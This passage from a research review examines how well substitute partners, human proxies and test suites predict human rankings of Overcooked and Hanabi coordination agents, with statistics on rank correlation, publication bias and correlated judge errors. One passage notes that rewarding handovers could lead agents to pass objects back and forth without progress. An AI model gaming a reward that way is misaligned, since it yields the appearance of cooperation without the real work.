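|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
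| Varied pool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Growing pool | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank agreement with people | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | – | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The last row is Spearman's correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, and there are $n$ methods without ties, it is

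$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In Counter Circuit, the human proxy's ranking differs from people's by two places for hidden-utility self-play and by two for the varied pool, and it matches theirs for the rest. The squared differences add up to $4+4=8$, so the rank correlation is $1-48/120=0.60$.

Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways. A random ranking would have a correlation of 0.9 or more with the human ranking about 4 per cent of the time (5 of the 120), and 0.6 or more about 18 per cent of the time (21 of the 120). The self-play agents' correlation of 0.10 in Counter Circuit is no better than guessing, since 57 of the 120 rankings do at least as well.

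### Without the self-play method

People and all three substitutes put the self-play method last in both kitchens. That isn't a difficult judgement. In Wang and colleagues' full benchmark with biased partners, self-play came last in 22 of 27 comparisons. Researchers who use a test to choose between serious candidates want to know how it ranks the others, so it makes sense to recalculate the correlations without self-play:

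| Partners in the test | Coordination Ring, five methods | Coordination Ring, four methods | Counter Circuit, five methods | Counter Circuit, four methods | Pairs in the right order, four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased partners | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11 of 12 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 8 of 12 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 5 of 12 |

The squared differences are the same as before, but each one counts twice as much with four methods. The last column shows how many pairs of methods each substitute ranked in the same order as people did, across both kitchens. Guessing would put six pairs in the same order on average.

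A team using any of the three substitutes to choose one method for Coordination Ring would have chosen the varied pool, which is also people's first choice. In Counter Circuit, the team would have chosen people's first choice using the biased partners, their third choice using the human proxy, and the worst of the four methods using the self-play agents.

This is encouraging for biased partners, but a comparison of only four methods is weak evidence. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, of which four have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the human order and eleven have at least 0.2. Only a perfect match is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and that would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The biased partners' results are more convincing when the two kitchens are considered together. If the kitchens were independent, a test that ranked methods at random would do this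 well in both about once in 144 attempts. But Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of substitute, and the best of three random tests would do this well about once in 48.

The evidence that biased partners are better than human proxies is even weaker. Both rank the growing pool fourth and self-play fifth in each kitchen, as people do, and both make the same mistake in Coordination Ring. They differ only in Counter Circuit, where the biased partners order the top three methods as people do and the proxy reverses that order. A random order of three methods would match people's order one time in six and reverse it equally often.

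Including the two missing methods could also change the result. In Counter Circuit, the correlation for biased partners would still be 1 if biased partners and people ranked these two methods in the same places. In the worst case, for example if people ranked them first and second and biased partners ranked them last and second-last, it would be −0.29. There is no reason to expect so large a drop, but the correlation is sensitive to which methods researchers include.

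### How firm the human order is

Rank agreement treats the human order as the truth, but that order comes from a sample of games. The published ranks also don't show how large the differences between methods were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method truly delivers 0.1 soups more per game than another, and that the difference between a participant's two games has a standard deviation of 2.5 soups. With 145 participants, the average difference has a standard error of

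$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{145}}\approx0.21,$$

so the study would put the two methods in the wrong order about 32 per cent of the time. If the true difference were half a soup, it would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. A reversal of two nearly equal methods costs a team almost nothing, but it lowers Spearman's correlation as much as a reversal of two very different ones.

The leading methods in this study may have been close in performance, since people's rankings in the two kitchens have a correlation of only 0.60, or 0.20 without self-play. The human proxy's ranking in Counter Circuit is exactly the one that people produced in Coordination Ring, so a team that ran a human study in Coordination Ring and assumed the result would hold in Counter Circuit would have ranked the methods no more accurately than a team using the proxy.

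One explanation is that the kitchens favour different methods. Passing onions over a counter and keeping out of a partner's way are different skills, and an agent may have learned only one. The other explanation is that the top three methods are about equally good, so their order in a human study is mostly chance. If so, even a perfect test would match that order only by luck. Its correlation with the human ranking of all five methods would average 0.80, the same as for a test that ranked the two weakest methods correctly and guessed the order of the other three. Chance would then partly explain why the correlation was 0.90 and 1.00 for the biased partners but 0.60 for the proxy.

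Wang and colleagues' data could help separate these explanations. Researchers could repeatedly split the participants into two random groups, rank the methods by each group's results, and calculate how well the two rankings agree. If the groups' rankings agreed at only 0.7, a substitute that agreed with people at 0.7 would be about as good as another group of that size.

The same problem would affect rankings in the two standard kitchens where even self-play does well, and in the football scenario, where the four leading methods have ratios to the best response between 0.78 and 0.81. A human study that ranked these four methods in a different order wouldn't meaningfully contradict the test. The comparison with people covers two of the nine Overcooked kitchens in the benchmark's main results and doesn't cover football.

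Hidden-utility self-play trains agents with partners similar to the biased test partners, but this seems to have had little effect on the comparison. In Coordination Ring, the method ranked one place higher with the biased partners than with people. But it ranked just as high with the human proxy, and researchers build proxies from recordings of people, without adding any such biases.

### Paired results from other studies

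Most studies that test agents with both substitutes and people do so to show that a new method works. They firmly establish which method came first, but often not the order of the rest. Agreement on the winner still leaves a wide range of possible correlations. With four methods, the other three could be in reverse order, which gives

$$1-\frac{6(4+0+4)}{4\times15}=0.2.$$

With six methods, the lowest possible value is −0.14, even though both tests agree on the winner.

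In an early study by Strouse and colleagues, agents trained with fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than agents trained through self-play, together in a population, or with a human clone. They did so both with unfamiliar agents and with the 114 human participants.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a more recent method, cross-environment co-play. It first trains a pool of self-play agents in many computer-generated kitchens, then trains the final agent with that pool in equally varied kitchens. The final agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. The method ranked first in cross-play between seeds and in play with behaviour-cloned proxies, both averaged over the five original kitchens. It also ranked first among six methods tested with 73 people, significantly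 ahead of the other five. Its agent had not trained in the original kitchens, whereas four of the other five methods had trained separately in each one.

Here are these two studies alongside three that earlier sections described in more detail:

| Study | Result with substitutes | Result with people | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play (four methods, 114 people) | New method first | New method first | Same winner; correlation between 0.2 and 1 |
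| Cross-environment co-play (six methods, 73 people) | New method first in cross-play and with proxies | New method first | Same winner; correlation between −0.14 and 1 |
| Hu and colleagues' Hanabi bots (two bots, 20 people) | Other-Play bot ahead by about 1 point in cross-play | Other-Play bot ahead by 6.6 points | Same order, much larger difference |
| Carroll and colleagues (three methods, 60 people) | Agent trained with a human clone far ahead with a proxy | First in three kitchens, roughly level in two | Similar order, smaller difference |
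| Yu and colleagues, Distant Tomato (four methods, 12 people) | Hidden-utility self-play far ahead with a tomato carrier | Scores similar to the other methods | Lead disappears |
| Yu and colleagues, Many Orders (four methods, 12 people) | No advantage with a partner that loads tomatoes and delivers | Hidden-utility self-play first by 59 points | Lead missed |

In the studies where a new method ranks first, the tests and people agree on the best agent. The clearest disagreements come from tests with a single scripted partner, which is understandable because one script represents only one way of playing. With 20 varied partners, one unusual habit would be less likely to decide the ranking. The comparison between the two Hanabi bots is the least informative about ranking, since a random ordering of two bots would match people's ranking half the time.

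The two tests in the 73-person study also aren't exactly comparable, because the results with substitutes are averages over five kitchens, whereas each participant played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The human games lasted 200 timesteps, half the length of those in Wang and colleagues' study. About 36 people played in each kitchen and, with the invented numbers from above, two methods that differ by half a soup would come out in the wrong order about 12 per cent of the time. The new method's lead was large enough to show despite this, but the order of the methods behind it would be much less certain.

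In a separate test, the researchers ran the agents in 100 kitchens that none of them had trained in. The five methods trained in single kitchens (the four from the human study and self-play) failed there, and cross-environment co-play beat the most similar method, cross-environment cooperation. Nobody tested the agents with people in these kitchens, although the new method is supposed to be most useful in unfamiliar kitchens.

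*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) introduced cross-environment cooperation, which trains an agent by self-play in many generated kitchens, without a pool of different partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* says this method has worked well with people, even though it uses self-play. In Overcooked, the second paper's newer method does better than cross-environment cooperation both in cross-play and with people, so the two tests agree, but only about one pair of methods. In a simpler game, where two players must reach the same goal, cross-environment cooperation scored only about half as much as the newer method when both the partner and the goal locations were unfamiliar. The games are different, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results with people, but it means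 that a method's rank in one game may not carry over to another, whether researchers measure it with agents or with people.

The same study also allows a check on an indicator that requires no games with the tested agent: the variety among its training partners. For each of four methods, the researchers measured how much the training partners differed from one another in the original kitchens. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the winning method's partners scored 0.299, the lowest of the four, and the most varied pool scored 0.429. A team that chose the method with the most varied partners would have chosen wrongly. The measure ignores the variety of kitchens, which may have helped the winning agent more than extra variety among its partners would have.

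In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the agents' ranking depends on which cross-play measure is used. In the Counter Circuit results given earlier, ranking the three methods by cross-play score and by the gap between self-play and cross-play produces two orders with a correlation of only 0.5. Scores were generally lower with people, but that doesn't show whether the order changed. Researchers who want to report rank agreement should choose a measure before seeing the human results, so that they can't pick the one that agrees better.

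### Which results reach print

Agreement about the winner is weaker evidence than it looks when the winner is the researchers' own new method. Suppose 60 teams each develop a method that beats five others in cross-play, test all six with people, and publish only if their method wins again. If cross-play results did not predict results with people at all, the new method would still win the human study one time in six, and ten papers would appear. If cross-play were a good guide and the new method won four times in five, 48 papers would appear. In both cases, every paper would report that cross-play and people agreed.

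Published agreement between cross-play and human results isn't enough to tell these two worlds apart. A statistically significant lead for the new method helps, as in the studies of fictitious co-play and cross-environment co-play, because lucky wins of that size are much rarer. But these leads don't show how many methods did well in cross-play and then did worse than expected with people. A team may also improve a disappointing method and run another study, which is a reasonable way to develop an agent but makes the final comparison a poor test of cross-play.

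Some unfavourable results are still published. Yu and colleagues published the result in which their method's large lead disappeared, and Carroll and colleagues reported that one advantage was not quite significant before they excluded some games. Wang and colleagues had less reason to favour any one method. Two of them had helped develop the growing pool, which people ranked fourth in both kitchens. But the group had an interest in showing that their biased partners ranked agents as people did, so a separate team should repeat the comparison with new methods.

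Comparing the same method across papers can also help, since a method that is new in one study becomes a baseline in the next. Fictitious co-play came first in its own human study. People ranked it second in both of Wang and colleagues' kitchens, and it was significantly behind the winner in the 73-person study. Later methods may just be better. But researchers usually retrain the older methods themselves and may put more effort into their own, which can affect results with both substitutes and people. Both tests would then favor the new agent because it was trained more carefully, and their agreement wouldn't help anyone choose between two agents trained with equal care.

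### A planned test of cross-play

Simmons and colleagues published their cross-play results for the spacecraft-landing game before running the 100-person study that will check the rankings with people. These results already show that the outcome will depend on which cross-play ranking they use:

| Agent trained with | Rank with new partners from its own procedure | Rank with partners from other procedures | Rank over all four pools |
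|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster agents that learned with a fixed main-engine agent, saved at three skill levels | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A population of agents that train with one another | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Partners with human-like delays and limited perception | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| One partner that learns alongside it | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The first two rankings have a correlation of −0.4, so a ranking by people can't closely match both. The first comes from the unfair comparison described earlier, but a reader would get roughly the same ranking by collecting scores from separate papers in which each team used its own kind of partner.

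The top agents' scores are also close, with the four agents averaging 251.7, 250.8, 244.4 and 227.7 points over all four pools. Simmons and colleagues compared the agent trained with delayed partners with each of the others, using only partners from procedures unfamiliar to both. It was clearly ahead only of the agent in the last row, by 27.5 points (95 per cent interval 8.7 to 52.7). If people also rank that agent last, the correlation between their ranking and the ranking over all four pools will be at least 0.2, and it will average 0.6 if the order of the other three is random. A correlation of about 0.6 could therefore mean only that cross-play identified one weak agent.

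The planned study avoids several weaknesses of earlier studies. Each participant will play 20 games alone, 20 with each of the four types of agent, and 20 more alone. The researchers will train ten agents of each type and have ten participants play with each agent. Their statistical model separates differences between people from differences between individual agents of the same type, so that one unusually good training run doesn't make a whole method look better.

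Even so, the number of trained agents limits how small a difference the study can detect. Suppose that agents of the same type typically differ by 10 points with people. With ten agents of each type, this variation alone gives the difference between two types a standard error of

$$10\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{10}}\approx4.5$$

points. More participants wouldn't reduce it, because they would play with the same ten agents. The study could detect a difference as large as 27.5 points, but it couldn't reliably determine the order of agents that are only a few points apart.

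To test the rankings themselves, researchers would need many more methods. With four methods, only a perfect match is statistically significant, while with ten, a correlation of about 0.56 is enough by the same standard. Even with 20 methods, an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.92. Ranking individual agents instead of methods would enlarge the sample more easily, since laboratories often train eight or ten agents with each method. But agents trained with the same method tend to resemble one another, so 48 agents from six methods provide less evidence than 48 from different methods. Researchers should also calculate rank agreement separately within each method, because a test that is good at telling methods apart could still be useless for choosing which of ten training runs to release.

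## What a team score leaves out

If a test suite could predict exactly how many points each agent would score with people, developers could pick the highest-scoring agent without recruiting anyone. But they still wouldn't know whether people would trust the agent, have to work around it, or choose to play with it again. How much this matters depends on how often an agent's score doesn't match people's opinion of it.

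The best-known disagreement comes from Hanabi. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu and colleagues had people play with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules, and with an agent trained by Other-Play. Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports more generally that learned agents had moved slightly ahead of rule-based ones, but that people still considered the rule-based ones better teammates. Other-Play agents had done well in cross-play, and in Hu and colleagues' study one had scored higher with people than a self-play bot did. Even a test suite that predicted scores perfectly would not have shown that people would dislike such an agent.

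### Asking people about their partner

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires that work for both human and artificial partners. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements that begin "I had the feeling that" and cover topics such as whether the agent was dependable, whether it could use information the participant shared, and whether the participant could influence how it proceeded. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), the participant ("I supported the agent") and the partner ("The agent supported me"). Participants rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

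The researchers tested the questionnaires with 409 people: 94 students played Hanabi, 182 people checked encyclopedia articles with a chatbot, and 133 electric car drivers rated a trip planner on the first scale only. Participants answered the cooperativity statements consistently, with an average reliability of 0.93 out of 1, after the researchers dropped a fifteenth statement that people had trouble answering. Cooperativity ratings correlated at 0.74 on average with ratings of the partner's competence, and less strongly with warmth (0.57) and usefulness (0.53).

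In the Hanabi study, each student played two games with another person, two with Piers, a program whose rules came from human play, and two with an agent that had learned the game by playing with Piers. These are the average ratings:

| | Person | Rule-based program | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming, all nine statements | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
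| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the participant's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Students rated their own contribution about equally highly with every partner. Without the three statements about this, the gap in teaming scores between the human partner and the learned agent would be almost two points instead of 1.2, so the overall score understates how differently students saw their partners. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the score's three parts separately.

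The rule-based program came close to the human partner, with a small difference in cooperativity and no statistically significant difference in teaming. Students found out whether their partner was a person or a program after the games but before they answered. This may have affected the comparison with the human partner, but it can't explain the much larger gap between the two programs.

The result resembles that of Siu and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence that scores and opinions diverge, because the comparison doesn't include game scores. Attig and colleagues expected the learned agent to do badly, since agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with other partners. Students may have disliked it mainly because it played badly, and cross-play would probably have shown that. The researchers suggest comparing ratings with task performance next.

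### Working together or side by side

A team score also doesn't show how the partners produced it. In Counter Circuit, two cooks can pass onions across the counter, or each can make soup alone. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose a way to tell these apart. They describe each action $a$ by the facts that must be true beforehand, $\text{pre}(a)$, and the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$. Player $i$ depends on player $j$ if an earlier action by $j$ supplies what a later action by $i$ needs:

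$$\text{add}(a_j)\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i).$$

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which lets the other pick it up. The handover counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a served soup and doesn't simply go back to the first cook.

Biswas and colleagues applied the measure to four methods from Wang and colleagues' benchmark. In Counter Circuit, the growing-pool agent and the hidden-utility self-play agent both scored 120 points, or six soups, when each was paired with a copy of itself. The growing-pool pair averaged 10.23 constructive handovers, compared with 1.82 for the hidden-utility pair. Six soups require 18 onions and six dishes, so the hidden-utility partners worked almost entirely independently.

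The researchers then tested the agents with human proxies and with students. They recruited 36 students, five of whom took part in a pilot. These are the averages in Counter Circuit:

| Training method | Score with proxy | Handovers with proxy | Score with people | Handovers with people | People's offers left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing pool | 100 | 7.52 | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% |
| Varied pool | 140 | 1.05 | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% |
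| Hidden-utility self-play | 160 | 4.50 | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% |
| Fictitious co-play | 100 | 6.02 | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% |

(The varied pool has the same handover figures in self-play as with the proxy, so its 1.05 may be a copying error.)

An "offer" here means a person put something on a counter where the agent could have picked it up. People sometimes put an onion down just to free their hands, so an unused offer isn't always a refusal. But the agents behaved much the same way with a scripted partner whose whole strategy was to put onions on the counter for them, leaving 76 to 100 per cent of its offers unused. Two of the four agents never completed a constructive handover. A test with a scripted partner like this would have revealed the problem without involving any people.

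The proxy was less accurate. It produced about four times as many handovers as people did with the growing-pool agent, and about six times as many with fictitious co-play. Hidden-utility self-play scored highest with the proxy, while the growing pool scored highest with people. The human result is also uncertain, because in Wang and colleagues' larger study, hidden-utility self-play ranked first with people in the same kitchen and the growing pool ranked fourth.

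When the agents played with people, the correlation between scores and constructive handovers was only 0.19 in Counter Circuit but 0.81 in Forced Coordination. Biswas and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that the score is a good guide to cooperation where the task requires it. That is true but almost automatic, because the cooks in Forced Coordination have to pass three onions and a dish across the counter for every soup. With people, all four methods averaged about four handovers per soup there, so counting handovers is nearly the same as counting soups.

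A low handover count also isn't necessarily a fault. Two cooks who divide the kitchen and stay out of each other's way may work well and enjoy it. The measure counts only exchanges of objects, so it misses an agent stepping aside in a narrow corridor. The comparison doesn't relate handovers to participants' opinions, so it doesn't show whether people minded working with few handovers.

### Studies with both scores and ratings

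*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports both scores and ratings from the same 119 participants. It gives a fuller account of the experiment mentioned earlier in connection with *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*. The agent, TALENTS, sorts recorded play by artificial agents into styles, uses each style to predict its partner's next action, and chooses its own actions to suit the style that has predicted best. After each four-minute game, participants rated their workload, the team's fluency, their trust in the agent, coordination and satisfaction.

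TALENTS scored significantly higher than both comparison agents. One was trained as a best response to a pool of partners, and TALENTS also had a reported significant lead over it in fluency and trust ratings. The other, GAMMA, trained with computer-generated partners, and TALENTS had no reported significant lead over it in either rating.

This could mean that people didn't notice the improvement, but the ratings also came from fewer people than the scores did. The researchers excluded inactive players from the scores and discarded questionnaires from participants who answered trap questions incorrectly. The published degrees of freedom imply that the score analysis included about 86 people and the ratings analysis about 64. The smaller sample made the ratings analysis more likely to miss a modest difference in trust.

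*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) studied teams of two people and one agent. Thirty people took part, producing 90 recorded games, and the paper reports that its agent improved team performance compared with rival methods. With three players, the team score is a weaker measure of the agent's contribution, because the two people can do its work. If they would deliver eight soups on their own and nine with the agent, the agent adds only one soup, but a score of nine makes it look much more useful than that.

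Sheng and Paleja also tried to encourage cooperation during training, by rewarding an agent when its action makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. The reward for the effect of agent $i$'s action on teammate $j$ is

$$\max(q_{i\to j}-\omega_j,\,0),$$

where $\omega_j$ is the predicted probability of the follow-up given only the current situation, and $q_{i\to j}$ is the prediction once the agent's action is known. If an action raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.3. The agent's full reward averages this over its teammates. A suite could use the same calculation as a test, but the predictions come from games between artificial agents, and people may not follow up in the same situations.

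The researchers chose this reward partly because rewarding handovers directly could lead agents to exchange objects repeatedly without getting closer to a finished soup. A handover count in a published suite could give developers the same incentive. Biswas and colleagues' rule against returned objects prevents the simplest form of this behavior. In their preliminary experiments, a bonus for constructive handovers increased cooperation without noticeably reducing the score.

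Some evidence also suggests that scores are a reasonable guide to opinions. Wang and colleagues report that participants' rankings of the agents generally matched the scores. In the TALENTS study, the agent with the highest score also did better on the ratings that differed significantly. But in Yu and colleagues' Distant Tomato kitchen, participants preferred an agent whose score was no better than the others'. In Overcooked, then, a large difference in score probably predicts which agent people will prefer, though a small one may not. Scores may be a weaker guide in Hanabi, because a puzzling hint can frustrate a player even if the game ends well.

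### What a program can measure

People's opinions of agents may still be partly predictable from games without people. Siu and colleagues explored this in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). They had a wide range of published Hanabi agents play with one another, measured how each agent played, and selected some of them for games with people. These ranged from a program that makes random legal moves to SmartBot and three levels of Off-Belief Learning. According to Attig and colleagues, the study found that people rated agents more negatively if the agents made "dominated" moves, which lose the team a life or a card it could still have played. A program can count these moves in any game, with or without people.

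A program can also count blocked movements, idle time and handovers, but these counts depend on the partner. The proxy's inflated handovers show that even an accurate count with the wrong partner can be a poor estimate of what happens with people.

Trust is harder to assess without people. In the TALENTS study, participants answered the question "Did you feel comfortable depending on your teammate?" A model trained on earlier answers may predict new ones fairly well when ratings mostly reflect how competently the agent plays. In Attig and colleagues' data, ratings of cooperativity and competence had a correlation of 0.74, so they share about 55 per cent of their variation. Some of that overlap may exist only because the same people answered both questionnaires in one sitting. The remaining variation could come from qualities that a measure of good play would miss.

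Willingness to continue is at least visible in behaviour, because people either come back or they don't. It can also matter more than the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people play with an agent once a week. Agent A's teams deliver ten soups per game, but only 60 per cent of its players return each week. Agent B's teams deliver nine, and 90 per cent return. Over ten weeks, the expected total per original player is

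$$10\sum_{k=0}^{9}0.6^k\approx25\quad\text{for A, and}\quad 9\sum_{k=0}^{9}0.9^k\approx59\quad\text{for B.}$$

A test suite that perfectly predicted the score of each game would rank A above B. Ranking B first would require a model of when people give up, which researchers could build only from records of people who were free to leave. An ordinary human study might also rank A first, because paid participants usually finish the session whatever they think of their partner.

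### How people change over repeated games

People also adapt to an agent, which can hide its faults. Suppose a person playing with an agent that never gives way delivers five soups in the first game and, after learning to keep clear of it, eight in the tenth. With an agent that sometimes gives way, the same person delivers eight from the start. The scores would differ by three soups in the first game and be equal by the tenth, even though the person playing with the first agent would still be doing all the giving way. Researchers could detect this by asking people about their workload or by counting how often each player steps aside.

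A proxy that starts every game afresh can't learn to avoid the stubborn agent, so it would keep delivering five soups. It would underestimate the agent's eventual score but correctly show that something was wrong. People can also change in ways that don't affect the score, like the shift in roles that McDonald and Gonzalez observed. To reproduce such changes, a test suite would need records of the same people playing with the same agents many times.

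Ratings over a long partnership are even scarcer. Attig and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three studies examined one, and suggest following people over time to see whether good early experiences lead to a lasting sense of being a team. They also recommend asking for ratings after each encounter, because people who answer only at the end may merge different experiences into a single judgement. With ratings and scores from every game, researchers could see whether people come to like an agent as they learn to play with it or only tolerate it.

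## Whether combining the tests cancels their errors

The case for replacing people assumes that the tests make different mistakes, so that together they are more accurate than any one of them. Psychologists face the same question when they combine several aptitude tests to predict how well someone will do in a training course. Hall, in *Correlation-based Feature Selection for Discrete and Numeric Class Machine Learning*, gives a formula for this, which he credits to Ghiselli (1964). Suppose that $k$ tests have the same spread of scores, that each correlates $r$ with human results, and that each correlates $\rho$ with every other test. The correlation between their average and human results is then

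$$R=r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

As an illustration, take tests that each correlate 0.6 with human results:

| Correlation between tests | Two tests | Four tests | Ten tests | Unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the tests' errors are unrelated, but the tests still correlate with one another at $0.6^2=0.36$ because each partly measures how well agents do with people. In the last row, most of what the tests have in common is error, so four tests are barely better than one.

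A very small human study could match a correlation of 0.83. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents' true average scores with people have a standard deviation of one soup, and that scores in single games with the same agent have a standard deviation of two. The average of nine human games per agent would then correlate with the true averages at 0.83, and the average of three games at 0.65. Nine games would cost about $16 per agent at the $1.83 a game calculated earlier. If the agents were more alike, with true averages that had a standard deviation of half a soup, matching 0.83 would take 36 games per agent.

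Without human results, a team can't tell which row of the table it is in, because good and mediocre tests can agree with one another about equally well. Four tests that each correlate 0.9 with people and have unrelated errors would correlate with one another at 0.81, and their average would correlate with people at 0.97. Four mediocre tests with shared errors could correlate with one another at 0.80, but their average would correlate with people at only 0.65.

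### What averaging does to real rankings

Wang and colleagues' published rankings for two kitchens allow a small check using biased partners, a human proxy and self-play agents, but not unit tests. The average correlation between the three rankings is 0.73 in Coordination Ring and 0.33 in Counter Circuit. If we average each method's three ranks and leave out the obviously weak self-play method, the combined order matches human evaluation on 9 of 12 pairs of methods, compared with 11 for the biased partners alone, 8 for the proxy and 5 for the self-play agents.

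Averaging was therefore safer than choosing one test at random, but worse than using the best one. In Coordination Ring, people ranked fictitious co-play above hidden-utility self-play. The test with self-play agents gave the same order, but the biased partners and the proxy both reversed it, and so did the average. In Counter Circuit, the average put fictitious co-play first, although people ranked hidden-utility self-play first and the test with biased partners had matched them. These results show that averaging can go wrong, but four methods and two kitchens are too few to estimate how often.

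There is more evidence from panels of language models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

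$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Judges in other panels also shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still did better than any single judge, whereas Kohli's did no better than its best member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the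 training seed did not remove the shared errors.

The four tests in a suite differ from one another more than these judges do, since a unit test and a game with a human proxy measure different things, so their errors may be less alike. But the judges also came from different developers and looked diverse, and researchers discovered how much their errors overlapped only by comparing their judgments with correct answers.

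Giving more weight to tests that agree with the others can limit the effect of random errors, but it can fail when several tests share the same error. *CoEval* (2026) weighted a panel of judges this way. The panel's four good judges tolerated six additional judges that scored at random. When five judges with the same systematic error were added instead, they became the apparent consensus and reversed the panel's ranking.

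Adding a different kind of test may improve a suite more than adding another good test of the same kind. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the best judge to add to a group can be a less skilled one whose predictions differ from the others'. Suppose three tests each correlate 0.6 with human evaluation and 0.8 with one another. Their average then correlates 0.64 with human evaluation. Adding a fourth test just like them raises this to 0.65, while adding a weaker test that correlates only 0.4 with human evaluation, but 0.2 with each of the other tests, raises it to 0.70.

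### Using the suite as a gate

An average lets a high score on one test make up for a failure on another. If any serious failure should stop a release, it makes more sense to require a pass on every test. As in the earlier example, suppose that each of the four tests misses a bad agent with probability 0.3. Suppose also that a good agent passes each test with probability 0.9:

| How the tests relate | Bad agents that pass all four | Good agents that pass all four |
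|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 66% |
| Moderately related (latent correlation 0.5) | 7% | 74% |
| Independent, but 10% of bad agents have a flaw that no test probes | 10.7% | 66% |
| All give the same verdict | 30% | 90% |

In the second row, each test has a hidden score that determines whether the agent passes, and these scores correlate at 0.5. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses the same model for 14 simulated advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong on one item in 20 million. This rises to one in 2,000 when their hidden scores correlate at 0.2, and to one in 66 at 0.5.

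The third row assumes that agents with the unprobed flaw pass every test, so the rate is $0.1+0.9\times0.3^4\approx0.107$. Doubling the number of tests would lower it only from 10.7 to 10.0 per cent if the new tests also missed the flaw. A team in this position should look for an untested kind of failure before it adds more tests of the same kind.

The share of bad agents among those that pass the gate also depends on how many candidates are good. If 20 of 100 agents are good, about 13 of those 20 pass. With independent tests, fewer than one of the 80 bad agents would pass on average. With the unprobed flaw, between eight and nine would, so about 40 per cent of the approved agents would be bad.

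Requiring all four passes also rejects a third of the good agents. Requiring only three would keep 95 per cent of them, but would let through 17.5 per cent of the bad ones, assuming the same unprobed flaw. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. A laboratory choosing agents for a human study can tolerate some bad ones, because people will play with them before release.

### Where the tests may be blind together

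The tests are probably most alike in how little their partners react. None of the four normally uses a partner that learns from one game to the next, so an agent that gradually makes people passive or impatient could pass them all.

Tests that share data or a language model could make the same error. Suppose researchers train proxies on a set of recordings, then use the same recordings to find common preferences and to choose situations for unit tests. All three parts of the suite will leave out people who weren't recorded. In conversational tests, the same language model may play the user, rate the conversation and underlie the tested agent. The tests could then miss a phrase that confuses customers but is clear to the model.

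All four Overcooked tests can also run in the same five original kitchen layouts, so an agent that depends on some feature of these layouts could do well on every test. Testing in new layouts might reveal this dependence, but adding more partners wouldn't.

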